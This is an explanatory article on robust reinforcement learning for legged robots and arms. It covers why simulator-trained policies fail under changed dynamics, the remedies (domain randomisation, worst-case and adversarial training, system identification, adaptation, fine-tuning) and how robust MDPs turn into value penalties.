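# Robust reinforcement learning under unknown dynamics: the sim-to-real gap and state-space regularisation

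## Why do policies trained in simulators fail when the dynamics change?

Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce controllers that keep working when the system they control behaves differently from the one used in training. Its main application is robotics. Engineers usually train a walking controller in a simulator, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking, and then copy the controller to a real robot whose weight, joints and motors never quite match the simulated ones. Often they can't predict the mismatch.

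Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studies ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with three motorised joints in each leg. The robot's *state*, s, at any moment consists of 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rate of turn, the direction of gravity as measured from the body, and the angle, speed and torque of all 12 joints. Fifty times a second, the controller sends out 12 target joint positions, which form the *action*, a. The robot then moves into a next state, s′. The *transition dynamics*, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each possible next state, and so summarise the physics of the legs, motors and floor. At every step, a formula written by the engineer gives a *reward*, r, which might be high when the body moves at the commanded speed and zero after a fall.

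A *policy*, π, is the rule that maps the state to an action; here it is a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The *discount factor* γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that ANYmal earns 100 steps (two seconds) from now counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor together define a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

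Two further quantities do most of the work in training. V(s) is the return to expect from state s onwards under the policy. Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the robot first takes action a and follows the policy after that. For an ANYmal that is tipping sideways V is low, and comparing Q across actions shows which joint commands might still save it. The *Bellman equation* ties the two together:

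Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ], with s′ drawn from p(· | s, a)

The value of an action, Q, is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. That expectation depends on the transition probabilities p, so a Q learned in a simulator predicts returns under the simulator's dynamics. If the real robot has a different p, those predictions will generally be wrong, even if training went well.

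*Actor-critic* algorithms train two networks together. The critic estimates Q and is trained to reduce the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on recorded steps. The actor is the policy, and it is trained to favour actions with a high estimated Q. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard algorithm of this type, also rewards randomness in the actions, so that an ANYmal in training keeps trying different movements.

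### The gap as a difference between two decision processes

Moving a policy from simulator to robot involves two MDPs, the source environment and the target environment. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the *sim-to-real gap* of a policy as its score in the simulator minus its score in the real world, with the same yardstick on both sides. If the yardstick is the return, the gap is

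G(π) = J_source(π) − J_target(π)

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish this loss of performance from the reality gap, which they define as the difference between the simulated and real environments. For the dynamics, they measure the gap as the average divergence between simulated and real next-state distributions, over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. They argue that eliminating the gap is impossible but also unnecessary, because a policy can perform well despite it, and robust reinforcement learning relies on this argument.

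A small gap G does not by itself make a policy good, so the return on the target machine is a better measure. Singh scores walking policies between 0 and 1 by how closely the body follows the commanded velocity. A good policy scores 0.942, while standing still scores 0.069. A robot that stands still would score about the same in simulation and on the target machine, so its gap would be close to zero. Aljalbout and colleagues write the aim of transfer as minimising the gap, which, taken literally, would favour standing still.

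Da and colleagues trace the gap to four elements of the MDP, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, keep the same division:

- **Observations.** Real sensors are noisy, late and incomplete, while a simulator can hand the policy the exact state.
- **Actions.** The machine executes a command more coarsely, weakly or slowly than the simulated one does.
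- **Transitions.** The same state and the same action lead to a different next state.
- **Rewards.** Success in the simulator is not success in reality. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a part that a robot inserts to the right depth but that would not hold in a real fixture.

Errors in observation and errors in dynamics can look alike. A robot's leg may appear to be in the wrong place because a joint sensor is biased, or because the leg is heavier than the simulated one and really is in the wrong place. Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* that a method designed for one problem may not suit the other. To tell the two kinds of error apart, *Physical AI* recommends replaying the same sequence of commands in the simulator and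 on the hardware and comparing the responses.

The boundary between actions and transitions is partly a matter of convention. Da and colleagues count motor delay as an action gap, while *Physical AI* counts it under dynamics. If "action" means the number that the policy outputs, then everything between that number and the next state, including the motors, belongs to the transition dynamics. This convention is more convenient when the disturbance is unknown, because it doesn't require identifying the component at fault. Delay makes the convention harder to apply, because if a command takes effect two steps late, the next state depends on an action from two steps ago. The state then has to include past commands for the process to remain an MDP.

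### Which differences can a simulator represent?

*Physical AI* distinguishes two kinds of error in simulated dynamics. A parameter may have the wrong value, or the simulator may leave out a mechanism, such as the twisting of a cable or the give of a soft gripper pad. Measurement can correct a wrong mass, but no choice of parameters will make up for a missing mechanism.

Simulators leave out a good deal. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, mention friction, air resistance, noise and sensor delay among the things that idealised models often ignore. Aljalbout and colleagues go through the sources one by one, and for many of them the honest answer is "partly":

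| Source of mismatch | Usual treatment in simulators | Can a simulator represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, inertia | A parameter | Yes, though the value may be wrong |
| Joint friction, damping | A parameter | In simple form; real friction also varies with load and motion |
| Motor response, delay | Instant, proportional torque | Yes, given measurements; hidden filters in the maker's firmware are harder |
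| Contact with ground or objects | Point contacts, simplified friction | Approximately; deformation and slipping suffer most |
| Battery voltage | Usually absent | In principle; it depends on load, temperature and age |
| Wear, heat | Usually absent | Poorly, because the machine keeps changing |
| Airflow | Absent or simplified | Average forces yes, the course of turbulence no |

Turbulence is the extreme case because it is chaotic, so even a perfect model would not reproduce a given gust if the starting conditions differed slightly. Kuang and colleagues also cite wear and aerodynamic effects as disturbances that may be impossible to model in a simulator.

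Motors deserve a closer look, because they sit between every command and every movement. Many of their faults fit into parameters. *Contact-UAN* (2026) describes tests in which a deliberately altered simulator stands in for a real humanoid. The hardest version has more damping and friction in the joints, a delay of three steps, joint sensors that are off by 0.009 radians (strictly an observation error) and 2.5 times the rotor inertia. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) puts inertia and damping into one formula for the relative error of a simulated motor:

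ΔP(σ) = (I_sim·σ + D_sim) / (I_real·σ + D_real) − 1

Here σ is frequency, I is inertia and D is damping. The error tends to I_sim/I_real − 1 for fast movements, where the inertia terms dominate, and to D_sim/D_real − 1 for slow ones. A motor model tuned on slow motion can therefore be badly wrong in fast motion. Friction, outside loads and cogging (the uneven pull of the motor's magnets) add further disturbing torques.

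In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) found much the same problem on hardware. A motor model fitted mostly to steady running on a test bench mispredicted joint positions by 14.20 milliradians on average, and models fitted to recorded movements reduced the error to as little as 7.54. They then trained one walking policy with the simulator's default motor model and another with a refined one, and ran each ten times on a small legged robot. The policy trained with the refined model covered 1.64 m and veered 27° off its heading, compared with 1.12 m and 109° for the default. That is a large effect for a change in the motor model alone, but some of it could be luck in training because they trained only one policy with each model, and they tested only one type of motor.

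Sometimes a policy fails in situations for which no real-world data exist. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that the humanoid robot Digit fell whenever it had to walk backwards under a simulator-trained policy. The researchers wanted to correct the simulator with recordings from the robot, but the recordings contained no valid backward walking, and the fitting procedure found no parameters that reproduced the fall. Domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters, has a similar limit because it can only vary what the simulator contains.

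### From a small error to a fall

In a simple example, a simulated force of 1 N pushes a 1 kg mass along a frictionless rail, and the simulator advances in steps of 0.01 s. Each step adds 0.01 m/s, so the speed rises from 0 to 1 m/s in 100 steps. If the real mass is 20% heavier, the same push adds 0.01/1.2 = 0.00833 m/s per step, which is 0.00167 m/s less than the simulated gain.

Errors in speed, angle and torque can be compared by dividing each by the standard deviation of that variable in the training data. Kuang and colleagues feed their policies states normalised in this way. Speeds that rise evenly from 0 to 1 m/s have a standard deviation of 1/√12 = 0.289 m/s, so the normalised error is about 0.0058 per step for a mass 20% too heavy and about 0.0031 for one 10% too heavy. Either would be hard to spot in a plot of a single step. But the error has the same sign every time, and after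 100 steps the 20% heavier mass moves at 0.83 m/s, which is 0.17 m/s too slow, and is 8 cm behind. The total speed error is then a hundred times one step's error, whereas random, independent errors would partly cancel and add up to roughly ten times one step's error.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) contains a proof of the general rule. Let a model's one-step error never exceed ε, and let the true dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step. If model and reality start from the same state and receive the same sequence of actions, they differ after k steps by at most

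ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

On the rail, L is 1 and the limit on the error after k steps is kε, which the heavy mass reaches exactly. With L = 0.9, the error could never exceed 10ε. With L = 1.05, the limit after 100 steps is about 2,600ε. A legged robot that has begun to topple also has L above 1, because a small lean grows by itself.

A learned simulator's accuracy over one step can be a poor guide to its accuracy over longer predictions. Singh audited neural networks that predict the ANYmal D robot's next state and feed each prediction back in to make the next. Networks trained to predict one step ahead were more accurate at one step than networks trained on their own longer predictions, but after two seconds their error was 2.6 times as large.

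Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a policy reacts to the state. A policy that measures the speed on the rail can push harder when the mass lags, which stops the error from growing. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound on the lost return that allows for reactions. Its growth factor is L(1 + L_π), where L_π is how steeply the action changes with the state. The bound is a worst case, so it assumes that every reaction makes the error grow faster. It also holds only if γL(1 + L_π) is below 1. For γ = 0.99 and L = 1, L_π can be at most about 0.01, which means the policy hardly reacts. The formula shows what the loss depends on, but it is much less useful for predicting the size of the loss on a real robot.

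Accumulated error also carries the robot into states that never came up in training. There the network has to extrapolate, so its next action is likely to be worse and the robot drifts further from the training states. *Physical AI* recounts a classic result by Ross and Bagnell (2010) for policies that imitate an expert. If such a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the loss per step is at most 1, the extra loss over T steps can grow as T²ε, because one early mistake may spoil every step that remains. With one error per thousand decisions and 100 steps, T²ε is 10, whereas mistakes without after-effects would add a loss of about 0.1. Reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation here, since the robot also experiences the aftermath of its own mistakes during training. But the simulator computes that aftermath, and if its friction is wrong, a slip on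 the real floor leaves the robot in a different state than the simulated slip did.

Even when a simulator's errors are accidental, training systematically favours policies that benefit from them. Suppose a thousand gaits would all earn about the same reward on the real robot. The simulator's errors raise the computed return of some and lower that of others, so a search for the highest return will pick a gait whose return was raised. As the search gets harder, error accounts for more of the winning gait's lead. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this outcome inevitable for a powerful optimiser. Roboticists have long known about this effect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites work from 1995 on controllers that exploit differences between simulation and real physics.

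A more accurate simulator therefore need not give a better policy, and Singh found examples. A published network for ANYmal D produced policies that walked when Singh tested them in a separate physics model. Singh then fine-tuned copies of the network on data from that physics model. All 18 copies predicted its motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. These results are evidence that better average prediction is not enough. The tests covered one robot and one gait, used no hardware, and do not show which measure of accuracy would have predicted walking.

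Reward maximisation can also leave a policy with no margin, even when the simulator has no errors to exploit. Suppose a motor on the rail can push with at most 1 N, and the reward is the speed reached after one second. The best policy in the simulator pushes at full force throughout and reaches 1 m/s. Reaching that speed with the 20% heavier mass would take 1.2 N, which the motor cannot supply even with feedback. A policy that aims for 0.8 m/s scores 20% lower in the simulator, but it still reaches 0.8 m/s with the heavier mass because it needs only 0.96 N.

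Real robots show the same pattern. *AGILE* (2026), a report on training humanoids for five tasks, lists among its main failures overly aggressive policies whose motions the real motors could not follow. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a drop in battery voltage has a similar effect because it reduces the available torque, so a policy that relies on the maximum torque can no longer get it. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a curve of reward over a one-dimensional state. Ordinary training makes the robot spend most of its time where the curve is highest, even if that is a narrow peak with a drop beside it. They propose favouring states that are more stable under disturbance, even though this earns somewhat less reward when nothing goes wrong.

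## What do the usual remedies need to know in advance?

Most remedies for the sim-to-real gap include the target's dynamics, or something close to them, in training. This requires an engineer to know something about the disturbance beforehand or collect data on the target machine.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation starts with a list of the physical parameters μ that might be wrong, such as masses and friction. The engineer chooses a range for each, and the ranges together define a family of simulators. At the start of every training episode the program draws new values, and the policy has to earn its reward under the resulting dynamics. Training maximises the average return over the draws:

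max over π of E[ J_μ(π) ], with μ drawn from ρ

Here J_μ(π) is the return of policy π in the simulator with parameters μ, and ρ is the distribution that the engineer chose. The engineer then runs the finished policy on the robot without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

The method first became popular for images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using simulated pictures with random colours, lighting and camera positions. The idea was that, after enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation. Although the simulated pictures did not look like photographs, the network located real objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

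Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, applied the same idea to dynamics. They trained a policy to push a puck to a given spot on a table with a robot arm. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of every link, the damping of every joint, the puck's friction, the height of the table and the time between actions. The policy was a recurrent network, whose memory let it infer from the puck's recent motion how heavy or slippery the puck was. The critic also received the true parameters, which was possible because it was needed only for training in the simulator. On the real arm the policy performed about as well as in simulation.

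Later projects randomised more. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle a physical Rubik's Cube with randomisation ranges that grew as the policy improved. Legged robots now commonly learn to walk in thousands of parallel randomised simulators. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), As, Tirumala and colleagues trained one walking policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 with 128 randomised simulators and another with 8,192. The two policies scored about the same in simulation, but on the real robot the one trained with 128 was less stable and earned much less reward. A good score in simulation therefore doesn't show that training included enough variety.

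The randomisation ranges are difficult to choose. Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots*, settled on ±10% for the friction and ±5% for the inertia of a robot arm, because wider ranges made training unstable and narrower ones made the policy generalise less well. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that training diverges under strong randomisation. Its remedy is to start with narrow ranges and widen them gradually.

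Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that randomisation can succeed without any target data. They assume that one of the M simulators used in training has exactly the real dynamics. They measure how far the policy's return on the target falls short of the best return any policy could achieve there. This shortfall, unlike the gap G, is large for a robot that stands still. An episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so the shortfall cannot exceed H.

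The core of the proof is short. Suppose there is some policy whose shortfall is at most C in every one of the M simulators. Randomisation finds the policy with the best average return, so that policy's average shortfall is also at most C. Shortfalls are never negative. Even if all of them fell on the one simulator that matches reality, the shortfall there would be at most MC. The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small C, which uses its memory to learn about the dynamics it is facing. The resulting bound is of the order

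D √( M³ H log(MH) )

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The bound grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer.

D is finite only if the robot can recover from every state. A walking robot that cannot stand up after a fall breaks this condition, and Chen and colleagues show that the shortfall can then be proportional to H. Continuously varying parameters cause another problem because the bound is divided by the probability that a random draw lands near the real dynamics. If "near" means within a window covering a tenth of each range, that probability is 0.1 for one parameter and 10⁻⁹⁵ for the 95 parameters of Peng and colleagues, which would put the bound far above H and make it useless. Their arm still worked, perhaps because many of the 95 parameters hardly affect how a puck slides.

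The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas a motor's torque varies continuously. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds for randomisation require at least a finite set of actions. But when the disturbance is unknown, the most important assumption is that the real dynamics belong to the family. If they don't, the proof gives no bound.

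### Training for the worst case

A high average return can hide a few simulators in which the robot always falls. EPOpt, a method that Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2017, therefore trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns, for example the worst 10%. In *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) object that this sacrifices average performance, and they propose a compromise. In each round their algorithm draws 100 parameter settings, runs an episode in each and finds the setting p_w with the lowest return. It then gives every setting p the score

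return(p) − κ ‖p − p_w‖

and trains on the episodes whose score is at least as high as that of p_w. An episode is included if its return exceeds the worst one by enough to make up for the distance between the settings. In practice, the algorithm compares each score with those of the worst 10% of settings rather than with a single one.

The table gives their results for three simulated robots with varying density and ground friction. Each cell gives the average return, then the average over the worst 10% of settings.

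| Robot | Domain randomisation | Worst 10% only (EPOpt) | Monotonic robust policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (two legs) | 2,305 / 1,705 | 1,213 / 1,069 | 2,065 / 1,878 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 | 2,257 / 2,048 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 | 2,537 / 2,167 |

Training only on the worst episodes gave lower worst-case performance than plain randomisation on two of the three robots. Jiang and colleagues attribute such failures to unstable learning. Their method had the best worst-case performance on all three, with some loss of average performance on Walker2d and Half Cheetah.

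They also tested the policies outside the training ranges. The hopper, for example, trained with friction between 0.5 and 1.1 and was then tested with friction between 0.2 and 0.5. Every method did worse as friction fell, though monotonic robust policy optimisation kept a high return over a wider region. These tests show what happens when the training range is too narrow. They don't cover disturbances to anything left out of training, because they changed the same parameters that training did.

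Robust MPO, by Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), takes the worst case at every step, inside the Bellman equation, instead of over whole episodes. Like EPOpt, it requires the user to specify in advance which dynamics to prepare for. An overly wide range can also do more harm here than in ordinary randomisation, because the minimum may depend entirely on an improbable part of the range that an average would give little weight.

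### Training against an opponent

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses forces in place of parameters. Two policies train against each other in the simulator. The policy π controls the robot, and its opponent ν disturbs the robot's motion and tries to lower its return:

max over π, min over ν, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Training alternates between the two, so the robot's policy keeps meeting disturbances aimed at its current weaknesses.

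The mass on a rail shows why a force can stand in for a wrong parameter. Under a push of 1 N, a 1.2 kg mass accelerates at 0.833 m/s². A 1 kg mass accelerates at the same rate if an opponent pushes back with 0.167 N. Training a policy on the 1 kg mass against an opponent that may use up to 0.17 N prepares it for a mass 20% heavier. It also prepares the policy for a headwind or a slope that pushes back equally hard, even if nobody specified wind or slopes in advance.

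The designer still has to decide where the opponent can push and how hard. A force on a robot's torso is a poor imitation of a knee motor that responds late. The force limit matters just as much, because if the opponent on the rail is allowed more than 1 N, it can stop the mass from ever moving forward, and the policy learns nothing about driving.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for systems that are hard to stabilise, where learning to be a powerful opponent is easier than learning to keep the robot stable. An opponent that is too strong makes the data unrepresentative and training unstable, and can even leave the policy less robust than before. The paper uses a method from control theory to constrain both policies during training, so that the system's response stays in proportion to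 the disturbance. This improved robustness in simulation and allowed training against stronger opponents. On a real quadcopter, the resulting controller outperformed a conventional PID controller, which corrects errors by fixed rules. The constraint makes a strong opponent less harmful to training, but the engineer still has to choose what the opponent can do.

### Fitting the simulator to the target

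Engineers who can record the target machine's motion need to guess less. *System identification* searches for the simulator parameters that best reproduce the recordings. Bargellini and colleagues did this for a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. They measured static friction by slowly raising the torque on each joint until the joint moved. A genetic algorithm then tried many sets of values for friction and inertia, kept those whose simulated motion came closest to the real motion, and varied them further. After this, they added the ±10% and ±5% randomisation and trained a policy, which reached its targets on the real arm.

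The randomisation depended heavily on the measurements. In their formula for friction during motion, one coefficient per joint sets the overall size of the friction torque. Fitting multiplied this coefficient by 1.9 to 6.2, depending on the joint. A range of ±10% around the original values would have missed the fitted value for every joint. The fitted values made the simulator move like the arm, but they need not match the true friction, since they may partly make up for other errors in the simulator.

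Data can also determine the width of the randomisation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes two such methods. SimOpt adjusts the distribution of parameters until simulated motions match real ones, and BayRn adjusts it according to the return that trained policies earn on the real robot. Both need repeated trials on the robot. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that needs only existing recordings and chooses the distribution under which the recorded transitions are most probable. They prove that this distribution converges to the true parameters as the amount of data grows.

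Their proof requires recordings from which the parameters can be identified. On the frictionless rail, a recording of the mass coasting at constant speed would fit every possible mass equally well. The method can then only narrow the possibilities to the set of parameters that fit the data equally well. The proof also requires that one of the simulator's possible settings match the true dynamics. If the simulator lacks a mechanism, the estimate still converges to the distribution that best fits the old recordings, but that distribution may not predict new situations well.

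Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared three ways of using such data. They studied a simple class of systems with continuous states and actions, in which the next state is

s′ = As + Ba + noise

and the controller must keep a quadratic cost low. N experiments on the target give an estimate of the matrices A and B, and a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values. The controller can treat the estimate as exact, minimise the average cost over the region (randomisation), or minimise the worst loss within it (robust control). For large N, the proven limit on the extra cost falls as 1/N in all three cases. Randomisation matches the best possible rate, as does treating the estimate as exact. Robust control has a weaker limit, but its guarantee can begin with far fewer experiments because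 it can stabilise a system that is known only roughly. Fujinami and colleagues confirmed these trends numerically. Their results support worst-case design when data are scarce, at least for linear systems. They don't support randomisation over guessed ranges, since their randomisation is centred on measurements of the target.

### Adapting during use

A policy can also identify the dynamics while it is running. The recurrent policy of Peng and colleagues does this implicitly. They also describe an earlier system by Yu and colleagues, in which one network estimates parameters such as mass and friction from recent states and actions, and the policy receives these estimates as extra inputs. *Rapid motor adaptation*, developed for legged robots, is similar but estimates a learned summary of the dynamics rather than the parameters.

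Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, give an argument that some adaptation is necessary. Suppose a car can be in the same state on a dry road and on an icy one, but should brake late on the dry road and early on the icy one. The wrong choice loses at least δ on either road. A policy that sees only the current state must brake early with the same probability p on both. It loses at least pδ on the dry road and at least (1 − p)δ on the icy one, so it loses at least δ/2 on one of them. More training cannot remove this loss. The argument also applies to robust policies if they are fixed and have no memory.

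Han and Feng's own method summarises recent transitions in a variable z, which it estimates more precisely as transitions accumulate. Its critics predict the whole distribution of future rewards and safety costs, not just the averages. The policy can therefore act cautiously at first, when the estimate of z is poor, and take more risk later.

All these policies learn in simulation how to interpret the robot's behaviour, so they still need a suitable family of simulators. They also need some time on the target to observe that behaviour. If the robot falls within half a second under the new dynamics, the policy has very little data to interpret.

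### Fine-tuning on the robot

Reinforcement learning can also continue on the robot itself. This requires no list of disturbances, since the data come from the real dynamics, but As and colleagues found that the obvious way to do this often destroys the policy. They carried out more than 100 training runs on a Franka arm that lifts a cube, a Unitree Go1 that follows walking commands and a small race car that has to park. All three started with policies trained in simulation, using soft actor-critic.

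The trouble starts with the critic, because some of the Q-values it learned in simulation are too high on the robot. The actor shifts towards the overrated actions, which take the robot into states that the critic knows even less well, so its errors grow and mislead the actor further. As and colleagues interrupt this process in three ways:

- The critic trains on a mixture of old and new data, and the share of new data gradually rises to 100%. If the old data are unavailable, the unchanged policy first collects some on the robot.
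- The actor updates only once for every 20 critic updates.
- The actor also learns at a lower rate, so that a faulty critic can do less damage.

Their analysis explains the delay. If each critic update reduces the critic's error by a factor q, the error after M updates is qᴹ times the original. With q = 0.9, 90% of the error remains to mislead the actor after one update, but only 12% remains after 20. On all three robots, training improved the policy only with the slower actor. The arm, which at first often failed to grasp the cube, reached an almost perfect success rate after about ten minutes.

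The method requires that the robot survive its mistakes, that sensors measure the reward, and that a person put the robot back after each episode. It also offers no protection in the first episode, which the robot begins with the policy from the simulator.

### Stopping when the dynamics have changed

If a policy can't be made reliable under new dynamics, it might at least stop in time. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study this in *Learning When to Stop* for policies that imitate an expert. The learner receives recordings of the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the expert's states from the target environment. The dynamics of the two environments may differ in any way.

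Many policies agree with every recorded action and differ only elsewhere. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one of them to control the robot and a small group of others as validators. The robot acts as long as all validators would choose the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. The expert's policy also fits the recordings, but the learner can't identify it. The algorithm therefore uses the recordings from the target to choose validators that nearly always disagree before any other candidate would. As long as the validators agree, the robot is very probably doing what the expert would do.

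The guarantee is that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that, on the target, its cost up to the moment of stopping is close to the expert's. For deterministic policies and n recordings of each kind, both errors shrink roughly as √(log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Unusually, the guarantee places no limit on how different the dynamics may be, but it requires an expert who has already operated under the new dynamics. It also doesn't limit how often the robot stops on the target, so after a large change the robot might stop in almost every episode.

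In simulated tests, Goel and colleagues had the expert take over whenever the policy stopped, and measured how much of the gap in return between the unaided policy and the expert this closed. It closed 99.8% of the gap for a pendulum 40% heavier than in training, and 51% for a two-legged walker whose motors had only 40% of their normal torque. For the walker with 60% torque or with wind, it closed only 11–14%, and after a single shove it closed none. The validators react to unfamiliar states, and after the shove the walker's states soon resembled those in training. A real walking robot that stops in mid-stride may fall unless something else can take over.

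### When nobody listed the disturbance

In the remaining case, a robot meets a disturbance nobody listed, and there is no data from the target before first use. Supporters of domain randomisation can fairly reply that the list doesn't need to contain the actual disturbance, as long as some simulator in the family produces nearly the same motion as the disturbed robot. Aljalbout and colleagues state that randomisation can reduce every kind of reality gap, whereas adversarial training can reduce only gaps in actuation, perception and dynamics.

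Experiments support this. Peng and colleagues found that their policies tolerated large calibration errors and could adapt to dynamics well outside those in training. They also randomised the time between actions to stand in for the real controller's delays, without modelling how those delays arise. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) summarises the most relevant evidence, from Valassakis and colleagues, who found that simply applying random forces to the simulated robot was competitive with methods that adapt online, even when the simulator's model was wrong. The designer has to choose the size of these forces but doesn't need to list what causes the simulator's errors.

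How far such coverage extends depends on the situation. Suppose the simulator leaves out air resistance, which in reality pushes back on the 1 kg mass on the rail with 0.2 N for every m/s of speed. Under a constant push of 1 N, the real mass reaches 0.906 m/s after one second. A mass 10% too heavy, without air resistance, would reach 0.909 m/s, so a policy trained with masses up to 20% too heavy has already encountered almost the same motion. After ten seconds, the real mass moves at 4.3 m/s, but even the heaviest simulated mass would move at 8.3 m/s. The real mass also slows down when the motor switches off, which no simulated mass does.

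Real robots also encounter effects that their training did not cover. Before fine-tuning, the Franka arm of As and colleagues found the cube but often failed to lift it, mainly because the simulator did not capture the contact between gripper and cube or the appearance of the real scene. A fair test of the reply would randomise one parameter in training and disturb a different one afterwards, as Kuang and colleagues did in simulation. But an engineer working with a new robot has to watch it move to check whether the randomised family contains a good enough imitation of reality.

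## How can a worst case over dynamics become a penalty on values?

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) gave the idea of preparing for the worst case its standard mathematical form, the *robust Markov decision process* or robust MDP. It replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with an *uncertainty set* 𝒫 of transition functions, and judges each policy by its worst return over the set:

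max over π, min over p in 𝒫, of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The set usually surrounds a *nominal model* p₀, such as the simulator's dynamics. The minimum works like an opponent who knows the policy and picks the most harmful dynamics in the set. In the *robust Bellman equation*, the opponent picks at every step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[ V(s′) ], with s′ drawn from p

A program can start from any guess for Q and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, just as in an ordinary MDP. Finding the minimum takes the most computation, because the program has to do it again for every state and action in every round. For some uncertainty sets, the program can skip this search because the minimum equals the ordinary expected value minus a penalty that depends on the value function. Training can then use the nominal model alone,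 without simulating any disturbance.

### An opponent who chooses afresh at every state

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the opponent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. Sets of dynamics with this property are called *rectangular*. In a state-action-rectangular set, the opponent chooses separately for each pair of state and action. In a state-rectangular set, the opponent chooses separately for each state, but the actions in that state share one disturbance budget.

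Real disturbances are rarely rectangular. Suppose the mass on the rail weighs between 0.8 and 1.2 kg and moves against air resistance. A heavy mass is worse while the motor pushes because it gains speed more slowly, but a light mass is worse while the motor is off because the air slows it faster. A rectangular opponent can make the mass 1.2 kg during the push and 0.8 kg during the coasting, even though a real mass stays the same throughout. The robust value is therefore lower than the worst return with any fixed mass, and a policy trained on it may be more cautious than necessary.

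Without rectangularity, the worst dynamics in one state depend on the opponent's choices in other states, so the problem no longer splits into one small minimisation per state. An engineer could handle a single unknown mass by trying many values, but Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Most robust methods use a rectangular set, which adds pessimism but makes the problem tractable.

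### From a ball of probabilities to a norm

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, derived the penalty for uncertainty sets shaped like a ball. Take one state and one action, and write the disturbed probability of each next state as p₀(s′) + u(s′). The opponent may choose any changes u whose Euclidean length, √(Σ u(s′)²), is at most α. The expected value then splits into two parts:

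Σ p₀(s′) V(s′) + Σ u(s′) V(s′)

Only the second part depends on the opponent. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't fall below −α‖V‖, where ‖V‖ = √(Σ V(s′)²) is the norm of the value function. The opponent reaches this limit by choosing u = −αV/‖V‖, which takes most probability from the best states. The robust Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ( E₀[ V(s′) ] − α‖V‖ )

where E₀ is the expectation under the nominal model. The minimum has disappeared, and a penalty on the value function has taken its place.

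Suppose an action can lead to three next states with values 10, 6 and 2 and probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with no discounting. The expected value is 7 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 8.4. The norm of the value vector is √(100 + 36 + 4) = 11.83, so a ball of radius 0.1 subtracts 1.18 and leaves a robust value of 7.22.

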